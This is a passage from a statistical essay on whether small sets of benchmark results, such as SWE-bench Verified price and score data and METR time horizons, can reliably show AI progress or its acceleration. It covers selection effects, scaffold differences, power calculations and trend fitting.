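| 9 | $400 | No |
| 12 | $50 | Yes |
| 15 | $800 | No |

A line fitted to the logarithms of all six prices is exactly flat. The three prices left after filtering fall fourfold a year and lie exactly on their fitted line, so the filter created a decline and removed the scatter that would have been a reason to doubt it.

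In the MIT data, the estimated annual reduction factor on SWE-bench Verified was 4.7 with the filter and 1.6 without it. The filter also raised the estimate in every other comparison the study reports. The largest increase was for open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, from 1.2 to 4.6.

Gundlach and colleagues prefer the filtered sample because it reflects what cost-conscious buyers would choose. They attribute the slower decline among all models to developers pursuing other goals, such as faster responses or abilities the benchmark does not measure. A model built for speed may seem overpriced for its SWE-bench Verified score, but that would not show that software work had stopped getting cheaper.

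This is a good reason to track the best deal available, but it does not make the filtered trend a fair test of whether prices fell. The lowest price for a given score cannot rise while older models remain on sale at their old prices. Selection and the researchers' explanation both predict a faster fall in the filtered sample, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show how much each contributes.

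Shuffling the dates would help to separate a real price decline from one the filter produces. An analyst could randomly assign the 21 dates to the 21 pairs of price and score, apply the filter, fit the price equation, and repeat this thousands of times. The average result would show how large a decline the filter produces when there is no trend. The researchers have published their data and code, so others could run this check. Until someone does, the 1.6-fold estimate is the safer guide to whether the typical price fell, although its interval is also too wide to answer the question.

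### The models that are missing

Even the full set of 21 points is a selected sample, with almost no open-weight models and no models without a matching price. Gundlach and colleagues also dropped results that did not specify the model version, as well as prices listed as zero, which they took to be promotional offers.

Missing models can make a large difference to a price trend. Four models on the Vals AI leaderboard scored between 71.0% and 71.4%, and their average cost per task ranged from one cent for MiMo V2.5 to 96 cents for Qwen 3.5 Plus. If a dataset included only one of them, its price for that score could differ almost a hundredfold depending on which one it was. If the missing models are mostly recent and cheap, as many open-weight models are, the price fell faster than estimated.

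The absence of open-weight models also affects the Pareto filter, which can compare a model only with earlier ones in the data. A proprietary model stays in the sample if the earlier open-weight model that would have beaten it was never tested.

Evaluation cost is another reason for gaps. At the Vals AI prices, one run of all 500 tasks costs about $2,000 with Mistral Medium 3.5, $960 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5 with MiMo V2.5. Gundlach and colleagues describe such costs as a burden for small academic groups.

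If testers skip the most expensive models, the missing data depend on price, which is the outcome being studied. Suppose prices are falling and testers refuse any run above $1,000. The limit would exclude more models at the start of the period, when prices were higher, than at the end. The remaining early models would be unusually cheap, so the estimated fall in price would be too slow. The limit would also make higher scores look less expensive than they are, because it excludes the most expensive of the high-scoring models.

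These omissions bias the trend in different directions, and their net effect is unknown. The published interval doesn't account for them, because it is calculated as if the tested models were a random sample from the underlying trend.

### Who submits to the public leaderboard

The benchmark's public leaderboard has many more entries, but they are not a random sample either. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined all 133 entries on SWE-bench Verified up to September 2025. Companies had submitted 74, academic groups had submitted 42, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two.

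The first entries came from academic groups and scored up to about 20%. Companies began to submit in May and June 2024. The median score was 53.7% for company entries and 36.4% for academic ones. Some of that difference reflects the later dates of the company entries, but some may reflect larger budgets, since nearly all the top-scoring models are available only through paid services. A trend fitted to all 133 entries would reflect both improvement in the models and the arrival of submitters who could spend more.

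The 133 entries also use far fewer than 133 models. Fifteen entries used Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, twelve used Qwen2.5 alone, and ten used Claude 4 Sonnet alone. Others combined several models, and 18 did not name a model, so an analyst cannot match them to a model developer or model release date. The 11 highest-scoring combinations that Martinez and Franch list all included a Claude model, so the top of the leaderboard depended heavily on one developer's models.

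Different scaffolds produced very different scores from the same model. The median entry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.6% and the best scored 62.8%, slightly above the 62.4% median for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model could appear to be a large improvement or none, depending on which entries an analyst chose.

Martinez and Franch also point out that submitters may test several models and report only the best result, which will tend to be too high by chance. With the 1.5-point standard deviation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the best of five identical runs would be on average 1.7 points above the agent's true score, and the best of ten 2.3 points above. A constant excess would not affect the slope, but the trend would be too steep if submitters made more attempts as competition grew. Princeton University avoided this problem by submitting 21 entries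 that used the same scaffold with different models, including those that scored poorly.

### Scores that are no longer comparable

Scaffold differences also limit which models belong in the same trend. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that differences in set-up make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark.

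There is no standard correction for the effect of the scaffold, because the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5.4 scored higher with OpenAI's Codex than with a plain command-line scaffold. On the Vals AI leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.5 scored about 6 points lower with Codex.

The scaffold also affects price. With Anthropic's Claude Code instead of Vals AI's standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 3 points lower but cost about a third as much per task. This threefold difference is about as large as the yearly fall in cost that the MIT study was meant to detect.

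Developers' own figures are also hard to compare because their methods change over time. According to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), a compilation of Anthropic's reported results, the 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not use the custom scaffold behind earlier scores. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised that model's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 came from 25 trials with a modified prompt. The table compares Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 and its predecessor with results from two outside testers, each of which used its own standard set-up.

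| Model | Reported by Anthropic | Epoch AI | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 77% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Gain | 0.5 points | 2 points | 1.8 points |

The two models came out 73 days apart, so these gains work out to about 3 points a year in Anthropic's figures and 9 or 10 in the others. All three gains are small enough to be due to chance, but differences in method can change a trend's slope as well as the level of the scores.

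Using one scaffold for every model removes much of this problem. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new results from the benchmark's team because they were produced with one scaffold and not reported by the developers. But a common scaffold does not suit every model equally. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed tasks because they could not use the tools provided. If developers later train their models to use such tools, scores will rise even if the models are no better at finding and fixing bugs. Scores from a common scaffold measure progress in working with that scaffold, while developers' figures are closer to the best performance each company could achieve.

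A common scaffold also has to change eventually, which shrinks the set of comparable models. After its February 2026 overhaul raised scores, Epoch AI retested only key models. An analyst then has to choose between a short series of comparable scores and a longer one with a jump at the overhaul.

In the invented example of five models tested over two years, scores rose by 13 points a year. If a new scaffold had added 8 points to the last two scores, it would account for 4.8 of those 13 points. The analyst could estimate the scaffold's effect in the regression, but if no model had been tested with both scaffolds, only comparisons between models tested with the same scaffold would help to measure the trend. The spread of the dates, Sxx, would fall from 2.5 to 0.625, which would double the standard error if the scatter stayed the same. The regression would also lose one of its three degrees of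 freedom, raising the multiple for a 95% interval from 3.18 to 4.30. Together, these changes would make the interval 2.7 times as wide.

Retesting old models with the new scaffold would avoid most of that loss, because each retest measures the jump directly. Retesting gets harder over time, as companies withdraw old models and testers such as Vals AI drop the benchmark.

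## How many models would be needed to detect progress?

If the price of a given score on SWE-bench Verified really fell 4.7-fold a year, a study like MIT's would need about 38 data points to have an 80% chance of ruling out a constant price. MIT's study had 13. If the price only halved each year, such a study would need about 190.

### The planning rule

Under the normal approximation, a 90% interval excludes zero when the estimated slope is at least 1.645 standard errors away from it. The true slope b has to be further from zero than that, because about half of all studies produce an estimate below the true value. In 80% of studies, the estimate is higher than b minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% of studies to detect the trend, we therefore need

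b − 0.84 × SE ≥ 1.645 × SE, or b ≥ 2.49 × SE

With a 95% interval, the first multiple is 1.96 instead of 1.645, and b has to be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero.

*A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987) derives the same rule for ecologists and applies it to aerial counts of California sea otters. If the otters increased by 10% a year, five annual surveys with one flight each would have a 72% chance of detecting the increase. A second flight each year would raise that chance to 95% by making each count more precise. More precise scores would help much less in detecting benchmark trends, because nearly all the scatter comes from differences between models.

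The main way to reduce the standard error is therefore to add models. If the new ones have the same scatter and the same spread of dates as the old ones, the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. A study that had n₀ data points and a standard error of SE₀ would then need

n = n₀ × (2.49 × SE₀ / b)²

### Data points for a price trend

The Pareto sample for SWE-bench Verified had 13 data points and a standard error of 1.06. A 4.7-fold annual fall in price is a slope of 1.54 in the logarithm of the price, so detecting it would require a standard error of at most 1.54/2.49, or 0.62. The actual standard error was 1.71 times as large, so the sample would need 1.71², or 2.9, times as many points, which is 38.

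| True fall in price each year | Slope in log price | Data points needed, 10% level | Data points needed, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 17 | 22 |
| 4.7-fold | 1.54 | 38 | 48 |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 75 | 95 |
| 2-fold | 0.69 | 190 | 240 |

The 13 points were nearly enough to detect a tenfold fall. Slower falls need far more data, because halving the slope quadruples the number of points required. Using the t distribution instead of the normal approximation would add about two points to each of the first two rows and change the others by a smaller proportion.

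The 38 points are ones that survive the Pareto filter, so testers would have to evaluate more than 38 models to get them. The filter kept 13 of 21 points on SWE-bench Verified, and at that rate 38 surviving points would take about 61 tested models. But the filter becomes stricter as earlier models accumulate. On GPQA-Diamond it kept only 53 of 138 points, and at that rate 38 surviving points would take about 99 tested models.

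An analyst who skipped the filter would need much less testing, because every tested point would count. With the standard error of 0.84 for all 21 points, the formula gives almost the same requirements as in the table. Detecting a 4.7-fold fall, for example, would take 39 points, a little under twice the number in the study. But the typical price may have fallen more slowly than the best price. If it fell 1.6-fold a year, as the study estimated for all models, detecting the fall would take about 410 points.

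These requirements are rough because they depend on the residual scatter, which the study could only estimate. *Sample Size Calculations in Simple Linear Regression* (Guan, 2019) describes this as a general problem in planning a regression, since the planner has to know both the scatter and the spread of the dates in advance. With ten degrees of freedom, a 90% interval for the true variance of the scatter runs from 0.55 to 2.5 times the estimate. The number of points needed is proportional to that variance, so the requirement of 38 could be anywhere from about 21 to 97.

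### Models for a trend in scores

For scores, Gundlach and colleagues report a standard error of 0.50 logits a year across all 21 data points. With that error, detecting a true rise of 1 logit a year at the 10% level would take 21 × (2.49 × 0.50 / 1)², or about 33 models. Detecting a rise of half a logit a year would take about 130. At the 5% level, the same rises would take 41 and 165 models.

A rise of 1 logit from a score of 50% is a gain of 23 percentage points, and a rise of half a logit is a gain of 12.

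Enough models exist to detect the larger of these trends. The Vals AI leaderboard has 85, which would be plenty to detect progress of 1 logit a year if their scatter and dates resembled those in the MIT data. It also lists a cost for each of its 88 entries, so it may be large enough to detect a 4.7-fold fall in price. It would be too small to detect a twofold fall, with or without the filter.

### If the models are related

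The planning rule assumes independent data points. If models from the same developer share part of their error, the required number is multiplied by the design effect. With a design effect of 2, detecting a 4.7-fold fall requires 76 data points instead of 38.

Testing more models from the same few companies also increases the design effect. Suppose five developers have m models each, and that both the errors and the dates of one developer's models have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect for a slope is then approximately 1 + (m − 1) × 0.09. It reaches 2 at about 12 models per developer, or 60 in total, which is still short of the 76 needed. Adding more models also raises the number needed, and the total doesn't reach it until about 109 models.

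If the regression ignores who made each model, more models from the same five developers would never make a threefold fall detectable. Detecting one takes 75 independent models, and however many models the five developers released, they would provide no more information than about 56 independent ones, so the regression would need models from more developers.

### Why a longer window helps more

So far, all the extra models have come from the same 18 months. Waiting for new releases is more effective, because it adds models and also spreads the dates further apart. For n models evenly spaced over a window of T years, the standard error of a trend in scores is approximately

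SE ≈ s × √12 / (T × √n)

where s is the residual scatter. If models arrive at a steady rate, n grows in proportion to T, and the standard error falls in proportion to T^(3/2). Tripling the number of models in a fixed window divides the standard error by √3. A longer window achieves the same reduction when T^(3/2) has grown by a factor of √3, which means that T has grown by the cube root of 3, or 1.44. Testing 63 models from the original 18 months would therefore be no better than testing 30 models from 26 months.

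| True rise in scores (logits a year) | Score after a year, starting from 50% | Models needed within 18 months | Months needed at the same rate of release | Models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 130 | 33 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 520 | 52 | 61 |

Collecting data over a longer period helps most when the trend is slow. The MIT researchers could have detected a rise of half a logit a year by adding 109 models from the original period, or by extending their data by 15 months and adding only 18.

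Gerrodette found the same trade-off with sea otters. If the population grew by 5% a year, detecting the growth would take eight annual surveys over seven years. Surveying every third year would take nine years but only four surveys.

A longer window helps less in detecting the price trend if scores keep rising, because date and score then become more correlated. A 4.7-fold fall in price would become detectable after 26 months if this correlation did not increase, but after about 29 months if scores kept rising at the same pace with the same scatter. The time needed would rise from 32 to 41 months for a threefold fall, and from 44 months to more than six years for a twofold fall.

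### The same problem in environmental records

Climate scientists have to plan for trends that take decades to detect. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the number of years of monthly measurements needed:

n* = [ (3.3 × σ / |ω|) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) ]^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ω is the trend per year, and φ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. The multiplier is 3.3 instead of 2.80 because the formula is for 90% power at the 5% level. The exponent is 2/3 because, as before, the standard error is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2.

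The MIT data have 14 points a year, close to the 12 in a monthly record, so the formula is a reasonable check on the calculations above. It gives about 2.3 years for a scatter of 1.04 logits, a trend of 1 logit a year and no autocorrelation. Scaling up from the MIT standard error gives 2.1 years at the same significance level and power.

Autocorrelation lengthens the wait because a run of high values can look like a trend. For a trend of 5% a decade with noise of 10%, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detection takes 16.3 years if the months are independent and 23.4 years if the autocorrelation, φ, is 0.5. Benchmark scores could also be autocorrelated if several developers adopt a new training method within a few months of each other, since consecutive releases would all score above the trend line. An autocorrelation of 0.5 would lengthen the 2.3 years to 3.3.

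φ is also hard to know in advance. In an example based on ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives a required time of 13.6 years. With φ estimated from only two years of data, the 95% interval for that time would run from 9 to 20 years. Thirteen or 21 models would give an even poorer estimate of φ than those 24 months.

### What a longer window assumes

A longer window gives a more precise estimate of the rate of progress only if that rate is constant. The record score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 1.8 logits in the year after the benchmark's launch. OpenAI's figures for the next six months imply a rate of only 0.7 logits a year, and the record then rose by 1.7 logits in about five months. These records come from different scaffolds, and part of the variation may be chance. But if the pace did change, a line fitted to the whole period would give a precise estimate of the average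 rate without describing the rate in any part of the period. Distinguishing real changes of pace from chance takes more data than detecting a trend.

Scores also have to remain comparable for the whole period. Weatherhead and colleagues studied what happens when a station replaces an instrument and all later readings shift by an unknown amount. In an example with ultraviolet radiation, detecting a trend took 11.9 years with no shift, 15.7 years with a shift a quarter of the way through and 18.9 years with one halfway through. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while avoids most of the delay. Retesting old models after a change of scaffold does the same for a benchmark.

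For SWE-bench Verified, the 29 months needed to detect a 4.7-fold fall would have run from April 2024, when the MIT data begin, to about September 2026. Epoch AI changed its scaffold in February 2026, about three-quarters of the way through that period, and Vals AI made its final update to the benchmark in September 2026. A 4.7-fold fall would therefore have become detectable at about the time the benchmark went out of use, and a threefold fall would have taken another year to detect.

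### Why the calculation starts from hypothetical rates

The rates in the tables are assumptions about the true trend. Power can also be calculated from the study's own estimate. The 4.7-fold estimate and its standard error of 1.06 imply a power of a little under 40%. Researchers call this "observed power", and some use it to interpret a result that was not significant. They take low power to mean that the study could easily have missed a real effect, and high power to mean that the effect is probably absent.

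Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this calculation adds nothing, because the p-value completely determines observed power. A p-value at the significance threshold gives an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value gives less. The MIT estimate's p-value of 0.18 and its degrees of freedom are enough to calculate its observed power.

Relying on observed power can also make evidence that prices fell look like evidence that they stayed constant. A second study with 13 points might also estimate a 4.7-fold fall, but with a standard error of 0.90. Its 90% interval would run from 0.91 to 24, barely including a constant price, and its observed power would be nearly 50%. This study would be stronger evidence than the first that prices fell, because it has the same estimate with a smaller standard error. Judged by observed power, however, it would be stronger evidence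 for a constant price, because it had more power and still found nothing significant.

A related mistake is to treat the smallest effect a study could reliably detect as an upper limit on the true effect when the study finds nothing significant. With 13 points, the planning rule gives 80% power to detect a 14-fold annual fall in price, or a 17-fold fall using the t distribution. The price could still have fallen faster than that, because the study's interval extends to 32-fold and, as Hoenig and Heisey point out, the data do not refute any value inside an interval.

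Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that researchers treat power calculations done before a study as always desirable and those done afterward as suspect. A calculation done beforehand can also mislead if it uses a poor estimate. If researchers collected 38 points because they trusted the 4.7-fold figure, but the true fall was threefold, their study would have only a 55% chance of detecting it. If the true fall was twofold, the chance would be 30%.

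Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, accept power calculations after a study if the assumed effect size comes from outside the study's data, and they recommend trying a range of plausible effects. Outside estimates of how fast benchmark prices fall vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work that found falls of 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, 24.5-fold on another, and 10- to 1,000-fold in the price per token. None of these figures is for software engineering. Gelman and Carlin also warn that published effects tend to be too large, so it would be safer to plan for a threefold fall than for a tenfold one.

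### When a small study does find progress

A study with too few models will sometimes find a significant result, but its estimated rate will then usually be too high. With the same standard error as MIT's, a study would find a significant fall only if it estimated a fall of at least 6.9-fold a year, because the MIT interval extends by that factor in each direction. If the true fall was threefold a year, any significant fall it found would be more than twice as large as the true one.

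Gelman and Carlin measure this error with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their direction, divided by the true effect. The table applies their method to the MIT study's standard error, at the 10% significance level and with ten degrees of freedom. The averages and ratios are in logarithms of the price, and the third column converts the average back into a yearly fall in price.

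| True fall in price each year | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 15% | 13-fold | 3.7 |
| 3-fold | 24% | 14-fold | 2.4 |
| 4.7-fold | 37% | 15-fold | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 63% | 20-fold | 1.3 |

If a study of this size found a significant change in prices, its estimate would average 13- to 15-fold a year, whether prices halved each year or fell nearly fivefold. If prices really halved each year, about one in nine significant results would wrongly show them rising.

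With 38 points and a true fall of 4.7-fold, the average significant estimate would be about 5.8-fold, a much smaller error. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem mainly when power is below 50%, and that sign errors become common only when it is below 10%.

Even a large study can exaggerate an effect if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research on births suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

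Gundlach and colleagues reported the MIT estimate for SWE-bench Verified even though it was not significant, so it did not go through this kind of selection. It may still be too high because of the Pareto filter. Selection would become a problem if many groups fitted price trends to a dozen models each and published only the significant ones. The published rates would then all show prices falling more than tenfold a year, even if the true fall was threefold.

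## Can a handful of models show whether progress is speeding up?

A handful of models can show that progress is speeding up only if the change is very large or the trend is already known very precisely. Detecting a change in pace as large as the trend itself takes about 16 times as many models as detecting the trend.

### Why a change of pace is harder to detect

For n models evenly spaced over T years, the slope of a single line again has a standard error of about s√12/(T√n), where s is the residual scatter. To look for a change of pace, an analyst fits one line to the first half of the period and another to the second half. Each line covers T/2 years and n/2 models, so its standard error is

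s√12 / ( (T/2) × √(n/2) ) = 2√2 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the single line. The analyst then subtracts one slope from the other. The errors of the two slopes are independent, so the subtraction multiplies the standard error by another √2, and the total is 2√2 × √2 = 4 times SE. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so reducing it fourfold takes 4² = 16 times as many.

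In the MIT study, the trend in scores had a standard error of 0.50 logits a year. An estimate of a change in pace halfway through would have a standard error of about 2, so a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the change only if the change was at least about 5 logits a year. A rise of 5 logits would take a score from 50% to above 99%. Detecting a trend of 1 logit a year takes about 33 models (see the previous section), but detecting a change of 1 logit a year in the trend would take about 530, six times the number on the Vals AI leaderboard.

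These figures assume the change came exactly halfway. People usually ask whether progress has sped up recently, which is harder to answer because the second line then covers a short period and few models. The table gives the number of models needed as a multiple of the number needed to detect a steady trend of the same size. The last column assumes the pace changed without a sudden jump in level, so the two lines have to meet.

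| Share of the period after the change | Standard error, relative to a single slope | Models needed, separate lines | Models needed, lines that meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| One quarter | 8 times | 66 times | 38 times |
| One tenth | 32 times | 1,000 times | 340 times |

The table also applies only if the analyst knew the date of the change in advance. An analyst who chooses the date by looking at the data needs stronger evidence, because one of the many possible dates will probably show a sizeable difference by chance.

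### From task results to a doubling time

Most of the evidence on acceleration comes from METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, which took human experts anywhere from a second or so to 30 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted this curve to each agent's results:

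P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a task that takes 30 minutes. The curve averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

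In the second step, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend line by regressing the logarithm of the horizon on release date for 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

METR calculated this interval by resampling tasks and runs, which leaves out uncertainty about the choice of models, as in its study of merge decisions. The omission makes little difference here because the growth in horizons, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, was far larger than the scatter around the line. The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log horizons. With 12 models, that implies a slope at least 15 times its standard error and a regression interval of about 180 to 240 days, nearly the same as METR's.

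A t-ratio of 15 divided by four is almost four, so if the pace had doubled halfway through the six years, the change would have been almost four standard errors from zero. But the change people suspected came in 2024, near the end of the series. With METR's release dates, a doubling of the pace at the start of 2024 would have been only about two standard errors from zero.

### The check on SWE-bench Verified

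Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, using existing results for six models. The horizon doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They gave no confidence interval for the 70-day estimate, but they published the six horizons, so we can calculate one.

| Model | Release | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
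|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

A line fitted to the logarithms of the values in the last column gives a doubling time of 70 days, matching METR's figure, with a 95% interval from 45 to 151 days. On METR's own tasks, the same six models give a doubling time of 155 days, with an interval from 92 to 493. Both sets of results show clear growth, but the pace is uncertain by more than a factor of three in each.

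Growth was probably faster on SWE-bench Verified for these six models, even though the two intervals overlap. Both sets of horizons come from the same models, so they can be compared model by model. The ratio of a model's SWE-bench Verified horizon to its other horizon rose over time, with a p-value of about 0.02.

METR attributes the difference to the benchmark's time estimates. Annotators had sorted the tasks into four time ranges, assuming an engineer who already knew the code, and METR turned each range into a single number. It counted tasks in the range below 15 minutes as taking 3.9 minutes, but its contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of them, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Two one-to-four-hour tasks took about as long as estimated. The easy tasks therefore looked much shorter than they were, which lowered the horizons of the weaker, mostly older models and made later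 growth look faster.

This could explain the whole difference. The tasks of one to four hours are 31 times as long as the easiest ones on the annotators' scale, but only four times as long by the contractors' times. Adjusting for this would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 170. The correction is rough because it depends on seven attempts at six tasks. The two earliest models are also weak evidence for the trend, since their horizons of about a minute are shorter than any of the task lengths METR used and are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

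### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend, and that growth looked faster from 2024 on. They had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on only seven frontier models. A trend from 2023 on, without METR's shortest tasks, gave a doubling time of 172 days, which was shorter than 207 days but within the margin of error.

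A single year can establish little, because estimates of the doubling time in 2024 vary widely. METR estimated 143 days from its full set of tasks, but an exploratory analysis without the shortest tasks gave about three months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Whether progress appears to have sped up or slowed down in 2025 therefore depends on the estimate used for 2024.

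In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The table compares the old and new doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Period | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The new estimates are stronger evidence of acceleration, because the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 now lies entirely below the estimate for the whole period. But much of the change between the two columns came from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The estimate of slower progress before 2023 also depends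 on just three models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), which METR didn't test on the new tasks.

The estimates kept changing as METR added models. *AGI Progress Journal*, a blog that tracks such figures, gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 122.6 days in February 2026, with an interval from 99.6 to 149.1. The blog's own estimate for the latest six months was 45.5 days. By the rule above, so short a period provides very little evidence for a slope. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones.

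Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models covered most of that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the scale may account for part of the apparent speed-up in those years. It can't explain the later growth, because on the new tasks the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every four months in the harder range.

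### How a trend can be clearer than its points

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. METR could still give the doubling time to within about 20%, despite this much uncertainty about a single model.

Part of the reason is that horizons grew so much. On the new tasks, they rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 5.0 months. Using either end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval, 170 or 729 minutes, would change the doubling time only to 5.8 or 4.2 months.

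Every model also attempts the same tasks so, as with scores, an unusually easy set raises every model's result and has little effect on the slope. METR's interval for one model includes this shared error, but the error largely cancels in comparisons between models.

Error from the choice of tasks cancels completely only if it affects every model equally. Weak models' horizons depend mostly on short tasks, while strong models' horizons depend mostly on long ones, so a few unusually easy long tasks would raise only the latest models' horizons and steepen the trend. This is roughly what happened when METR changed its tasks.

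ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the same pattern for errors in the human completion times. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while an error of plausible size in all the human times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

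The newest models matter most for detecting a recent change of pace, and their errors are the least likely to cancel out. The 12-hour time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut that horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Leaving them out changed the estimates for most other models by only 5% to 10%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 40% cut equals about three months of progress, so the choice of tasks alone could determine whether the latest point looks well ahead of the trend or close to it.

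Longer horizons make the problem worse. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Four curves through the same data

An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so acceleration bends the line upward. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tested trends in which ability follows a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law, or an S-shaped curve that levels off. It used one Bayesian model to estimate the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every task together, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

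All four curves fitted about equally well. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate. The forecasts differed much more. The table gives the dates, with 95% intervals, when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
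| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-shaped curve almost never reached either level. Each interval assumes that its own curve is correct, so someone who reads only the first row will be far too confident about the date. The author points out that the intervals are also too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as exactly known.

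The power law can describe growth that is faster or slower than exponential, and when it was fitted to the data, the estimated exponent ruled out slower growth. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the author's initial assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

METR replied that its measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author refitted the curves to all the data and again found little difference in fit. The longer series has a visible kink at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which none of the four smooth curves follows well. The author had considered two straight lines with a break between them but did not fit them.

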